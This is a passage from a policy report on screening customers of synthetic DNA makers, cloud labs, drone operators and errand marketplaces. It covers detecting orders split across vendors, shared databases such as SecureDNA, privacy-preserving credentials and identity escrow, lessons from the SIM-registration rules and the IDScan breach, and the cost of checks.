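Proposals for a central body are more than 20 years old. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church suggested a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders, look for related orders at other companies, and alert the seller and the police. When the US government drafted its first screening guidance, some commenters asked for a shared list of approved customers. Officials rejected the idea in 2010 because companies would have had to reveal their customer lists to one another, and the shared list would have needed constant updating.

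A list of refused customers would be much shorter, but a mistake on it would do more damage. Companies also refuse orders for harmless reasons, such as a missing permit or an incomplete form. A useful warning would therefore give the reason for the refusal, and the company that received it would ask more questions before deciding for itself. Deciding separately would generally reduce the antitrust risk too, because competitors who agree to shut out a customer may face a claim that they organised a boycott.

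### Resellers

Carter and colleagues describe middlemen in the DNA trade who differ widely in how well they know the people who use the DNA. A national reseller may pass many orders to a foreign manufacturer and handle the delivery, but have little contact with the users. A company that builds customised viruses for delivering genes has more contact with its customers. A university's core facility, which provides specialist services to the university's researchers, handles few orders and knows its users well. The DNA maker may know equally little about the end user in all three cases, but the core facility can answer its questions much more easily than the reseller can.

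IGSC members agree not to sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers unless the resellers identify the end users and show that those users meet the usual requirements. The IBBIS customer forms require a reseller to prove that it is a genuine business. A reseller that orders a sequence of concern must also find out who the end user is, where they work and what they plan to do, and attest that it will do its own screening.

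These duties work only if resellers say they are resellers. One that claims to be the end user will receive the ordinary form and checks. Carter's team consider supply chain screening the least developed part of customer screening, and say the industry needs to understand its supply chains better before anyone can enforce a standard.

Resellers also have a commercial reason to withhold their customers' names, since a manufacturer that learns them could sell to those customers directly. With an attestation, the reseller keeps the names and promises the manufacturer that it has checked them. But the manufacturer then cannot tell when two resellers are buying for the same person.

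A cloud lab is in a similar position when it orders DNA for a customer's experiment, because only the lab, not the DNA manufacturer, knows who the customer is. The 2024 American framework dealt with this by treating cloud labs and contract research organisations as providers with their own screening duties.

### What companies would have to share

To detect a split order, somebody has to compare orders placed with different companies. The table covers one arrangement already used in banking and three designed for DNA.

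| Arrangement | What companies share | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's proposed network | Ordered sequences and details about customers | The network's analysts, who send alerts to members |
| Voluntary sharing between US banks | Facts about suspicious customers and payments | Other registered financial institutions |
| SecureDNA | Coded fragments of each order | A database that learns of dangerous matches and which provider sent them |
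| S. 3741, a US Senate bill | Orders for potential sequences of concern | The Commerce Department or an organisation it chooses |

### MITRE's network and the aviation model

A safe harbour is a legal promise that companies will not face penalties for sharing information under agreed conditions. Seltzer's team use the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme as their model. Through it, American airlines and other aviation organisations pool safety data, which analysts use to find system-wide hazards that a single airline might never notice. MITRE has long managed the pooled data, so it has relevant experience and perhaps an interest in running a similar programme.

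A network of DNA companies could compare orders as they arrive and alert its members to a possible split order or to a customer trying one company after another. It could also measure how often either happens, which nobody now knows. Old orders would show which sequences some companies flag and others ignore, which would help the groups trying to agree on a common list.

The proposal acknowledges that sequences can be trade secrets and that a network of competitors could create antitrust problems or expose members to lawsuits. To reassure companies, the network would collect as little data as possible, protect it with technical safeguards and bind members by strict agreements. The network would also need most of the industry to join. Companies would have to benefit from voluntary membership, whereas they would accept compulsory membership to avoid penalties or keep their federally funded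 customers.

The aviation programme shows that competitors will pool sensitive data under legal protection, but not that they will hand over their customers' identities. Airlines share data mainly to prevent accidents, and analysts can often find a hazard without knowing who was flying. Analysts looking for split DNA orders eventually need to know who placed them, and that person may be trying to avoid detection.

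The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a way to share data about potentially malicious buyers of synthetic DNA. That month, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) proposed dividing access to a shared database. All screening companies would see the list of dangerous sequences, but only federal agencies, or an outside body working for them, would see the combined records of customers and orders. This would keep customer lists away from competitors, but foreign companies and their customers might not want an American agency to have those lists.

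### How American banks warn each other

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 already gives banks and other financial institutions a safe harbour for sharing information about customers and transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorism. To be protected from liability, each institution has to register with the Treasury's FinCEN office, confirm that the institution it shares with has registered too, and keep what it learns secure. Institutions are still not allowed to reveal whether anyone has filed a suspicious activity report.

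Sharing is voluntary, and banks can send information directly to each other. A bank that receives odd payments can ask the sending bank what it knows, and together they may understand a series of transfers that made no sense to either alone.

The arrangement depends on somebody becoming suspicious first, so it works better against venue shopping than against split orders. A DNA company that has just refused a customer knows what to warn others about, but companies that have each received a harmless-looking part of an order have no reason to call anyone. The statutory protection also covers only financial institutions, so cloud labs and drone companies would need a separate law.

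### Private matching

SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss non-profit, compares orders automatically, so nobody has to be suspicious beforehand. Its developers tried to do this without exposing the customer's sequence or the list of dangerous ones. Baum and colleagues describe the main steps:

1. The provider's software cuts the ordered sequence into short, overlapping fragments.
2. It turns each fragment into a code, with help from separate servers that hold a secret key but cannot read the fragment.
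3. A database compares these codes with codes made in the same way from dangerous sequences. Identical fragments give identical codes.
4. The provider learns whether anything matched. The database learns the length of the order and which dangerous fragments it contained, but cannot read anything else.

In the current system, five servers each hold a share of the key, and at least three must take part before a provider can screen an order.

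To look for split orders, the database logs the dangerous fragments it detects. If fragments from one pathogen accumulated across several companies, SecureDNA could alert the companies or the police. The companies could then pause unfinished orders and require proof of authorisation for any further pieces.

The log records which company received an order, but not which customer placed it. This protects privacy and should reduce antitrust concerns, since companies learn nothing about their competitors' customers. It also makes an alert harder to interpret, because five orders related to the same virus could come from one person or from five laboratories that study it. To find out, each company would have to question its own customer, and somebody would then have to compare the answers.

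The developers tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 anonymised sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The system recommended refusing 0.27 percent of them unless the customer had authorisation. Thirty of those recommendations were false positives, about one for every 5,000 sequences tested. This is encouraging for ordinary order screening, but the paper reports no comparable trial of split-order detection, where the hard part is telling a coordinated purchase from normal research.

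SecureDNA could detect split orders only if most providers used it. Governments could instead require their own companies to keep logs, but Baum's team doubt that countries would share them. They hope it will be easier to trust a non-profit in a neutral country, with a system that Americans, Europeans and Chinese developed together.

### The bill before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would require companies that make DNA and sell it in the United States to participate in a central mechanism for finding orders split across companies. Their screening systems would have to be able to send the mechanism information about orders for potential sequences of concern in a way that protects privacy. Customer information sent to it would be exempt from public-records requests, and a company that broke the screening rules could owe up to $750,000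 in damages.

The bill, which has not become law, leaves the design to the Commerce Department. Much would depend on how the department defined a "potential" sequence of concern. Under a narrow definition, companies would report only orders that already looked dangerous, and the mechanism would miss the pieces that were most important to compare. A broad definition would capture more of those pieces, but also many more orders from honest customers.

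The bill may also not cover firms that buy finished DNA and resell it. Its definition covers people who make and sell DNA, and it mentions resellers only in connection with DNA-making machines.

The November 2026 policy may provide another place to compare orders, because approved suppliers will have to use screening services that the government has verified. A service that screens for many suppliers could look for related orders across them, if the rules let it keep the necessary records. Hopkins recommends expanding the American screening industry, which could improve screening and lower its price. But with more services, each would see a smaller share of the orders unless they cooperated.

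A more modest remedy is to keep good records. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks providers to record orders so that investigators can trace a threat to its source, even if no single sequence would have raised concern. Companies would not have to share anything until an investigation began, so recordkeeping would avoid most of the privacy and antitrust problems. It might deter people who fear being caught, but it would identify anyone else only after the DNA had shipped.

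### Do 80 percent of providers have to screen?

Every one of these schemes would miss some companies. IFP argues that screening can still work well if roughly 80 percent of providers take part. It thinks some bad customers will not try at all if they cannot tell which companies screen, and those who choose a company that does may attract an investigation. In its view, people overlook these effects when they assume that one careless company undoes the work of all the others.

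The essay compares DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one. According to IFP, car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars carried one.

IFP also cites a model built with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. In the model, someone who wants dangerous DNA may be deterred or arrested before ordering. If not, the person either finds a company that doesn't screen or takes a chance on one that might. A company that catches the order may report it, and a customer who remains free may try again. Raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 percent makes almost no difference, but the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 percent. IFP treats 80 percent as a target rather than a threshold, since 75 percent would already reduce the risk substantially.

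The table shows how much a customer's chance of eventually getting a dangerous order filled depends on what happens after a refusal. This simpler calculation assumes that the customer chooses companies at random and that those that screen catch 90 percent of dangerous orders.

| Companies that screen | If every refusal ends the attempt | If half of refusals end it | If refusals have no consequences |
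|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 84% | 100% |
| 60% | 46% | 63% | 100% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% | 100% |

The last column assumes the customer can keep trying indefinitely. In that case, wider coverage only delays success, which is why warnings between companies and reports to the police are important.

This calculation shows no sudden improvement at 50 or 60 percent. The sudden improvement in IFP's model probably comes from assumptions about how deterrence and police action increase as more companies screen. The essay doesn't give the values used in the model, although the model is available on request. The general conclusion, that partial coverage helps if refusals have consequences, is more convincing than any particular percentage.

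The LoJack comparison also has limits. A professional car thief or money launderer risks getting caught with each new crime, while someone seeking dangerous DNA may need to succeed only once. Police could follow a LoJack transmitter straight to the stolen car, but a report about a refused order gives them only a lead.

IFP's argument also depends on customers being unsure which companies screen, and IFP warns in its essay against publishing a list of those that do. The government's list of approved suppliers under the November policy will reduce that uncertainty, although companies that aren't on the list may also screen.

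IFP's target refers to the share of companies that screen, not the share of DNA sold. The industry may therefore not have met it, even though Baum's team cite an estimate that IGSC members already screen 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis by volume. The target is within reach for longer pieces of DNA, because there are only about 200 providers and some 70 percent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. Up to five times as many companies make short strands.

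As IFP describes it, the model follows a customer who gets the material from one company at a time, so it doesn't show how many companies would have to take part in screening to detect a split order. There is even less reason to apply its figure to drones or errands, which have far more sellers and no agreed way to recognise a dangerous order.

### Laboratory work, flights and errands

Two DNA companies can compare orders because both receive strings of the same four letters, and they can use the genome of a known pathogen to recognize pieces that would fit together. Businesses that rent out robots, drones and automated laboratories mostly lack both a common format for orders and a reference that shows how separate jobs would combine.

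A program like Gault's prototype could put different cloud labs' protocols into a common format, but it would still need to know which combinations of steps were dangerous. Asking customers directly would be easier. A lab that receives a sample could ask who prepared it, what work others have already done on it and where it will go next, then confirm the answers with the previous laboratory. A dishonest customer might lie, but the lie would have to match records at several companies.

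Drone bookings are easier to compare, because every flight has a place and a time, even if companies record them differently. A shared register could show that several operators had received requests to photograph the same prison. For most addresses, nearly all matches would be false positives, since an insurer, a builder and an estate agent may all want pictures of the same house. The register would also reveal much about clients' business plans. Limiting it to a short list of sensitive sites would avoid most of these problems.

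Errands are the hardest to compare. Two customers can describe the same task in completely different words, and there is no standard list of the errands that make up a theft or a fraud, so software would have to work out the plan as well as find the errands that belong to it.

Companies could match customers across vendors more easily than jobs, because a passport number or payment card looks the same to a laboratory, a drone operator and an errand marketplace. They could turn such details into codes, as SecureDNA does with DNA fragments, and compare the codes to learn whether another company had refused the same person, without exchanging customer lists. This would help catch customers who go to another vendor after being refused. It would not detect a job split among vendors if none of them had questioned their part, and it would fail if the customer used someone else's account.

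For biology, IFP suggests letting researchers prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with different DNA providers and AI tools. This could save money and reveal suspicious activity across companies that no single company would notice. Whoever ran the system would have a detailed record of each researcher's work, so the privacy protections would matter as much as the identity check.

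### What a hired worker can see

When a job consists of errands, the worker is the last person with a chance to notice something wrong, but official fraud warnings show how little the worker may be able to see. The FBI's public guidance on money mules, who move money for criminals, says that some do not know they are part of a larger scheme and may believe they have found a real job or are helping someone they met online. The US Postal Inspection Service warns about a similar job in which people receive parcels at home and mail them on. Criminals have often bought the goods with stolen cards, but the worker sees only a box, a label and an employer who seems to need help with shipping.

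This can endanger the worker. In March 2024, a scammer used the Uber app to send a driver to collect a package from an 81-year-old man in Ohio whom callers had been threatening. The man thought she was part of the scheme and shot her dead. Investigators said she had known nothing about it. She had accepted an ordinary delivery, and the app would not have shown her what was happening at the address.

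The official warnings focus more on the working arrangement than on the task. They tell people to be suspicious of easy money from a stranger, a job with no clear duties, or an employer who wants to use their personal bank account. An errand marketplace could show workers these warning signs before they accept a job and let them report concerns without losing pay.

The marketplace could also notice patterns that no single worker can see, such as one account hiring several people to visit the same address, or many workers reporting the same customer. But even researchers who studied all of RentAHuman's public postings counted some harmless errands as abuse because similar ones could serve a worse purpose. A worker who sees one errand has much less information, and a marketplace cannot see the errands that the same customer has posted elsewhere.

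## Can customers be checked without ending anonymity or shutting out honest users?

To catch a customer who moves from vendor to vendor, somebody has to link that customer's orders, but many honest customers have good reasons not to want theirs linked. How far these aims conflict depends on whether the customer wants to be anonymous to the vendor, the public or the state, because a check can end one kind of anonymity without ending the others.

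### Anonymity from whom?

A start-up testing a new drug in a cloud lab might want to hide its name from the lab. The lab's staff can see every step of the experiment, and if they also know who ordered it, they may be able to work out what the company plans to sell. The contract can forbid them to tell anyone, but the trade secret is safer if they never learn the name.

Other customers trust the vendor with their identity but want to hide it from others involved in the job. A newspaper may hire a drone to photograph an illegal waste dump and not want the dump's owner to find out who ordered the flight. Someone who has left a violent partner may hire an errand worker to collect her belongings, and could be in danger if the worker learned her new address.

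Hiding from the state is harder, because police can demand a vendor's records, and records of drone flights would show who had photographed what. A person who films police violence may risk prison in some countries. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* makes a similar argument about phones. Mandatory SIM registration lets the state identify a card's owner and infer who is probably making a call, which the group says threatens vulnerable people and makes general surveillance easier.

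The case for traceability is strongest where a service can cause physical harm, because a victim needs to know whom to sue and the police need to find the customer before it happens again. These are reasons to let investigators learn the customer's name after something has gone wrong. They don't require the errand worker or even the vendor to know it, though other laws, such as sanctions or export controls, may.

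The hardest conflict is therefore over anonymity from the state. Requiring a court order protects customers where courts are independent, but does little where judges follow the government's wishes. A company with customers in both kinds of country would have to consider where it keeps its records and which country's courts can order it to disclose them.

Traceability is also not enough for the most dangerous orders, such as sequences of concern, because finding the buyer afterwards could be too late.

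### What happened when SIM cards lost their anonymity

Many countries have already ended anonymity for one cheap product, the prepaid SIM card. Buyers have to prove who they are before the card will work, and governments usually defend the rule as a way to fight crime or terrorism.

There is little evidence that compulsory SIM card registration reduces crime. *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016), a report from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, said there was no empirical evidence of a direct reduction. *Missed connections*, a law journal article, found that governments had offered only anecdotal evidence and that some case studies showed the opposite effect.

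Mexico is the closest thing to a test. It introduced SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted, according to a GSMA report quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*.

These sources have a stake in the issue, since GSMA's members have to carry out the registration and Statewatch and Privacy International campaign for civil liberties. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* also relies on the GSMA statement, so the two are not fully independent. None of the sources compares crime in similar places with and without registration, so the evidence does not show whether registration has a benefit.

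The likely reasons for failure also apply to rented courier accounts. Statewatch notes that a criminal can have someone else buy the SIM card, and GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns of an underground market in stolen or fraudulently registered cards. Identity records might be more useful to a laboratory that ships a sample or a company that delivers a robot, because these businesses at least learn where the goods went.

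### Honest customers who fail the checks

Customer checks work best for people with a university email address, a biosafety officer and a passport. DNA makers told Carter and colleagues that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email accounts, even when they work at well-established universities. A supplier that rejected every personal address would turn many of them away. Some reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur and by CEPI, an international organisation that pays for vaccine development, have no formal process for approving research, so they could not supply a biosafety approval.

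New companies are hard to check because an honest firm founded last month may have no publications, no grants and only a basic website, as would a front company. A business licence proves that the firm exists, but not that it has a legitimate reason to order a particular toxin gene. The supplier may have to talk to the founders or rely on an investor or landlord who knows them, and a small order may not pay for the time this takes.

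Some people cannot pass a check that requires official proof of identity because they have none. There are about 800 million of them, roughly one person in ten, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. The number has fallen from 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017.

The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, which uses the 2021 estimate, reports that more than half of these people were children whose births had not been registered. Among adults without ID in low-income countries, 46 percent said they lacked the documents needed to get one, 44 percent said the registration office was too far away, and 40 percent said getting an ID cost too much. Women in those countries were 8 percentage points less likely than men to have ID. Nearly 40 percent of people without ID worldwide had trouble getting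 a SIM card or phone service, so an identity rule meant for criminals can also cut off many other people.

Few of these people are likely to order an experiment from a cloud lab, but more might look for work on an errand marketplace or want a drone to survey a field. Remote services may also exclude people who do have a card. According to Biometric Update, close to 3 billion people have no access to a digital identity system, and a company that accepted only digital proof would shut them all out. It could accept a video call and a paper document instead, but that would cost more per customer.

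### The IDScan breach

Customers who pass an identity check may be harmed later if someone steals the documents they supplied. IDScan.net, a company in Louisiana, scans identity documents for businesses such as car rental firms, entertainment venues and cannabis shops. On September 1, 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal website was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Krebs on Security's *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (2026) linked his own stolen scan to a car rental counter where he and his mother had handed over their licences together. The timestamps on their scans were seconds apart.

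IDScan confirmed a breach within days. Its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) says an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from April 4 to September 2. The stolen data may include names, contact details, dates of birth, and driving licence and passport numbers.

IDScan's estimate of the damage is much lower than the sellers' claim. The company told the Illinois attorney general that between 13 and 15 million people were affected (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Repeat scans of the same people might account for some of the gap, but IDScan did not explain its estimate and said it had not seen all the stolen data because the sellers wanted payment. Krebs's blank search of the site returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each. That fits the sellers' claim to hold some 170 million documents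 of all kinds, but doesn't show how many different people they came from.

Krebs's licence was scanned in June 2025, and if IDScan is right about when the intruder got in, the scan was still in storage about ten months later. According to Krebs on Security's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026), IDScan kept every record by default. Customers on its cheapest plan could not change this setting, and only the more expensive plans let a business delete scans automatically. An industry analyst examined 26 companies in the same trade and found that ten published nothing about how long they kept images.

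A small drone or robot company may well buy the cheapest plan and leave the settings alone. It would hardly be safer for the company to store the scans itself, since it probably has no security staff. Customers who use more vendors also have more copies of their scans in storage. If each vendor had a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others, a customer with files at ten of them would have nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one would leak. Using a single specialist reduces the number of copies but puts everyone's in one place. IDScan, with roughly 120 staff, handled scans from about 30,000 locations.

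Leaked ID scans also weaken identity checks elsewhere. Some of the stolen files included infrared and ultraviolet images, which record hidden security features. Experts told Krebs that criminals could use these images to make better forgeries.

Six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four similar companies in November, urging them to collect, keep and share less personal information where possible (Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). State laws often conflict with this goal. Illinois makes cannabis shops scan every customer's ID but sets no deadline for deleting the image.

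A rental company can delete its image of a customer's licence and still help the police. If it records the customer's name, the licence number and the date of the check, investigators can ask the licensing authority for the rest of the details. A thief would get far less information from that record than from the image.

### Proving one fact at a time

With a verifiable credential, a vendor need not see the document at all. This is a digital statement, signed by an organisation that knows the customer, which the customer keeps on a phone and can show in part. Suppose a woman wants to rent a drone and fly it herself, and the company needs to know that she is a licensed pilot. One common design works like this:

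1. The aviation authority checks who she is and lists the facts it will vouch for, such as her name, date of birth, address and pilot's licence.
2. Its software pairs each fact with a different random number, *r*, and feeds both into a public function, *H*, to get a short code called a hash: *h = H(r, fact)*. Anyone with the fact and its random number can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the fact.
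3. The authority signs the list of hashes with its secret key. The signed list also includes a public key that matches a secret key on her phone. Her phone stores the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
4. When the drone company asks for proof of a licence, her phone sends the signed list, the licence fact and that fact's random number. It also signs a new message from the company, to prove that it holds the secret key and that nobody has merely copied the file.
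5. The company checks both signatures, recomputes the one hash and finds it on the list. It also checks that the authority has not withdrawn the credential.

The company now knows she has a licence, but her name and address remain unreadable hashes. Living people were born on only about 40,000 different dates, so without the random numbers the company could hash every possible birthday and see which one matched.

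The signature in this design is the same each time she shows the credential, so two vendors who compare records can tell that they served the same person. The authority can instead issue her a batch of single-use credentials with different random numbers, though vendors could still trace her with the authority's help. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem by convincing the vendor that she holds a valid signature without showing it. Digital rights groups have warned that the European Union's planned identity wallet could make people easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Linking credentials in this way is one way that could happen.

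A university could similarly vouch that someone works in its biology department. This would reveal little about who the person was if the university were large, but a similar statement from an institute with three employees would nearly identify them.

Proving that a customer is *not* on a list takes another step. Suppose vendors share a list of banned customers, each identified by a unique number. The keeper of the list sorts the numbers and signs a statement for each pair of neighbours, such as 120 and 340, that nobody with a number between them is banned. A customer whose credential contains the number 215 can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that their number falls in one of the signed gaps, without revealing the number or the gap. The keeper has to sign new gaps whenever the list changes, and the method fails if a banned person can obtain a second number.

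Sanctions lists are less suitable because they consist mainly of names, which are hard to match reliably. A trusted organisation would have to search these lists itself and sign a statement, valid for perhaps a day, that it had found no match.

### Keeping the name with somebody else

A credential that shows only that a customer has a pilot's licence won't help the police find a pilot who has hurt someone. One solution, called identity escrow, is to leave the customer's name with a third party who discloses it only when the law requires.

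1. A bank, public agency or identity company verifies the customer and issues a credential, with a different pseudonym for each vendor.
2. When the customer places an order, their software encrypts their name so that only the escrow holder can read it. It attaches a proof that the encrypted name is the verified one, so the vendor knows it is not storing a false name.
3. The vendor keeps the pseudonym and the encrypted name with the order. It can recognise a returning customer and ban one who causes trouble.
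4. If someone is harmed, investigators take the encrypted name and a court order to the escrow holder, who checks the order and decrypts that one name.

Several organisations can share the key, as SecureDNA's servers do, so that no single employee or hacker can unlock names. In a simpler version without encryption, the third party keeps a table of pseudonyms and names. Remote ID for drones already works much the same way, but whoever holds the table becomes as attractive a target as IDScan.

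| What the vendor uses | What a thief could take from the vendor | How investigators could find the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A scan kept on file | The whole document | Ask the vendor |
| A scan deleted after the check | Name and licence number | Ask the vendor, then the licensing authority |
| A credential showing one fact | That fact | Payment or delivery records, if there are any |
| A credential with an encrypted name | That fact and a name the thief can't read | Get a court order for the escrow holder |

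A customer who pays by card and gives a home address has identified themselves anyway, so the options in the last two rows protect customers only if the vendor handles payment and delivery with similar care.

Escrow also makes it harder to catch customers who go from one vendor to another. If each vendor knows a customer by a different pseudonym, vendors can't tell when they have refused the same person. The issuer could give each customer one extra pseudonym that is the same for every vendor but used only for sensitive orders. Vendors could then link a customer's requests for toxin genes or flights near prisons without linking ordinary orders.

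### What a credential cannot show

None of this reveals what a customer intends to do. If Turo's account is right, the men who rented the vehicles used in New Orleans and Las Vegas could both have supplied flawless credentials.

A signature also proves only that an organisation made a statement, and a careless university can sign a false one. The phone's secret key shows which phone answered, but the phone's owner may have lent it to someone or approved an AI agent's order without reading it. The credential does not identify the end user if the customer plans to pass the product on.

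Privacy can make a customer's purpose harder to judge. When a customer orders a sequence of concern, DNA makers compare the order with the customer's publications, which they can't do if they know only that the customer is a biologist. The customer would then have to reveal more, or a biosafety officer who knew the whole project could sign a credential for that specific work.

### What is available now

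The largest public scheme is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app meant to hold identity cards, driving licences and education records. The law behind it took effect in May 2024, and every member state is supposed to offer a wallet by December 24, 2026. Most will miss the deadline. On October 26, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, an online tracker covering 37 jurisdictions, listed three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots.

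In early December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would be ready in time and expected the wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, so even countries that have launched a wallet may have more to do. Estonia's information system authority (RIA) says in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that using one will be voluntary and generally free. Rental companies will therefore still need another way to check customers without one.

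Researchers have no equivalent that laboratories and DNA makers generally accept. Many scientists have an ORCID identifier, which links them to their publications, but anyone can register for one, so it doesn't prove the holder's identity on its own. Carter and her co-authors suggest connecting it to a verified identity. They also mention the data passports of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which help researchers show that they are allowed to use restricted genetic data. SecureDNA's scheme for biosafety officers' approvals is closer to what a cloud lab would need, because it covers permission to work with particular sequences, but it is still a pilot.

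## How many dangerous customers could screening find, and at what cost?

Nearly everyone who orders DNA, a drone flight or an errand is harmless, so even an accurate check will flag many more harmless customers than dangerous ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, 10 of them dangerous, and its check flags 90 percent of the dangerous customers and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 9 dangerous customers and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged customers would be dangerous.

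Suppose an employee then reviews every flagged customer and keeps the flag on 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones. About 8 dangerous and 50 harmless customers remain flagged, so roughly 1 in 7 is dangerous. That is few enough for the company to question each one closely. If it refused them all instead, it would turn away about six harmless customers for each dangerous one.

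### When both checks make the same mistake

These figures assume that the two checks err independently, so the second is no more likely to misjudge a customer whom the first misjudged. In practice, an honest scientist at a new company who uses a personal email address may look suspicious to both. If the reviewer kept the flag on 30 percent of the harmless customers instead of 5 percent, 300 of them would remain flagged, and only about 1 flag in 38 would be correct.

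A dangerous customer with a true identity and a clean record causes a worse problem. Suppose all ten are like this, the first check examines the order, and the reviewer looks only at who the customer is. The order check still flags nine of them. The reviewer finds that each is a real person with a real job, and keeps the flag on 5 percent of them, the same rate as for honest customers. On average, 0.45 dangerous customers would remain flagged among the 50 harmless ones, so the review would clear almost all the dangerous customers the order check had caught.

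If both checks looked only at identity and past conduct, even the first would flag these customers no more often than anyone else. It would catch one of the ten only by chance, about one time in ten. A reviewer therefore needs a reason to clear the order as well as the person, such as earlier work that explains why the customer wants this sequence.

### The cost of a flag

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites British estimates of what DNA makers spend on screening. For orders longer than 200 base pairs (the paired units of double-stranded DNA), legitimacy checks cost an average of £0.95 per order and sequence checks £0.10. For orders that the sequence check flags, the legitimacy check costs £73 and the sequence check £0.53. The two sets of figures are consistent if companies investigate about 1.3 percent of orders.

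The table applies these costs to the invented company, assuming that each customer places one order, the first check costs £0.10 and each flag costs £73 to review. It varies the number of dangerous customers because nobody knows the real number. For DNA, that number could be very low, since IFP reports no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

| Dangerous customers in 100,000 | Found after both checks | Remaining flags that are right | Cost per dangerous customer found |
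|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 in 63 | £103,000 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 in 7 | £10,000 |
| 100 | 81 | 6 in 10 | £1,100 |

The total bill is between £83,000 and £90,000 in every row, because nearly all of it pays for investigating harmless people.

The AI trial's estimates of the cost per flag were lower, at $14.04 for a human check and $1.18 for an AI-assisted one, but they excluded the cost of writing to customers and verifying their answers, which probably explains part of the difference from £73. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 per flagged order but notes that some companies report paying $20.

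RAND expects companies to become more cautious if the law makes screening compulsory. Using estimates from compliance staff at screening companies, it predicts that companies would flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders and release 95 to 99 percent of those after review. They would refuse up to about one legitimate order in 900, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 today.

When Franz and colleagues interviewed DNA makers and their customers, nearly all said the biggest burden was not knowing what counts as adequate screening. Companies can't tell whether they are spending too much, and scientists don't know which documents they will need. Franz's team suggests giving screening companies the US government's list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, so that approved researchers don't have to prove themselves again. If half of the invented company's false positives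 came from these institutions, the list would save it about £36,000. But the list would also make it easier for a malicious employee of a registered institution to pass screening, because reviewers find it hardest to question someone with a true identity and a clean record.

### Large contracts and cheap errands

A check costs about the same whether the customer spends $10 or $250,000. The table shows the two costs from the AI trial as a share of several prices. The errand price is invented, and a real check on someone hiring an errand worker would involve different searches.

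| Purchase | Price | Human check ($14.04) | AI-assisted check ($1.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cloud lab contract | $250,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.001% |
| Gene-length DNA order | $70–$210 | 7–20% | 0.6–1.7% |
| Picture in living bacteria | $25 | 56% | 5% |
| Errand | $10 | 140% | 12% |

IFP notes that American air passengers pay a security fee of $5.60 per one-way trip, about 2 percent of the average domestic fare, without much complaint. If rental customers will also tolerate 2 percent, a company could afford the human check on orders above about $700 and the AI-assisted check on orders above about $60. For a laboratory negotiating a yearly contract, even several days of investigation would cost little compared with the contract.

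Sellers of cheap services can spread the cost by checking each customer once. A manual check on someone who orders 50 errands a year would cost 28 cents per errand, though the result becomes less reliable if the account passes to someone else. The seller can also investigate only suspicious orders. If that meant 1 order in 100, manual checks would add an average of 14 cents to each order. DNA makers already work this way because they can tell from the sequence which customers to question. A drone company could use a flight's location for the same purpose, but an errand marketplace has only rough signs of which orders are suspicious, so it must either check nearly everyone or miss many of the people it wants to find.

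### The British and European cost-benefit studies

Whether these costs are justified depends on how much harm the checks prevent. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published an estimate for DNA screening in December 2025. According to Franz and colleagues, CLTR used the standard method for government cost-benefit studies and found that compulsory screening of orders over 50 base pairs would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. The benefits come from a lower risk of pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents. IFP puts the net gain at £150 million a year over 20 years. Together, the two figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million.

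The benefit of screening is roughly the yearly chance of a disaster, multiplied by the damage it would do and the share of disasters that screening would prevent. Screening would cost more than it saved if any one of these were more than about 71 percent lower than CLTR assumed, or if all three were about 35 percent lower.

The British government has not publicly accepted or rejected the estimate. In a written answer from February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), the minister Lord Vallance said that officials had invited CLTR to present the study and were still monitoring how many companies followed the voluntary guidance.

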